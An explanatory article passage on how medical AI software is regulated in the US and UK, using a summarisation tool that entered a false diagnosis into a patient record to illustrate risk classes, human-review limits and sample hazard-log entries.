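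The guidance is about software for professionals, so it does little to clarify the regulatory status of a chatbot that tells someone at home whether to go to hospital. The FDA says only that its existing policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

More specific rules may follow. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks and monitor them after launch. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments and that commenters disagree about the best approach.

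How independently a tool acts is hard to judge from its formal role alone. A tool that drafts replies for a doctor to approve has little formal independence, but it is in effect writing to patients by itself if the doctor has 36 seconds for each message and approves nearly everything. A regulator would need data on how often staff change or reject the output, and on how often they should have.

### Rules in the United Kingdom

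The UK classifies medical devices by risk. Nolan reports that Annie was in Class I, the lowest, which also includes bandages and examination lights. Software in this class is supposed to assist a clinician, who must review its output before acting on it or filing it. If clinicians rely on the output to make decisions about care, the software may belong in Class IIa, which has stricter controls. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that summarising a text changes it and so gives the software a medical purpose. Anima was seeking Class IIa registration at the time.

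England also has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. The hazard log lists the ways the software could harm a patient, how likely and serious each one is, and the planned steps to reduce the risk. The safety case is an argument, based on the log and other evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinician trained in safety must approve it.

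Two invented entries for a tool like Annie show how a log could cover both the error that came to light and the one that might not:

| Hazard | Possible cause | How it might come to light | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false diagnosis enters the record | Staff save the uncorrected draft | The patient gets an unexpected letter | Keep the draft out of the record until someone approves a final version |
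| A real diagnosis is missing from the record | The model leaves it out of the summary | Perhaps only when the patient becomes ill | Check a random sample of summaries against the original documents |

The practice that uses the software needs its own hazard log, which has to cover local conditions the manufacturer can't see, such as a reviewer who also answers the phone. Both the practice's log and the manufacturer's need revising when the model changes or an incident exposes a new hazard. Having a person review every summary would have looked like a good safeguard for Annie, and the reviewer did spot the error. But a log that listed only that safeguard would have missed that the software let the reviewer save the wrong version, which led to the letter.
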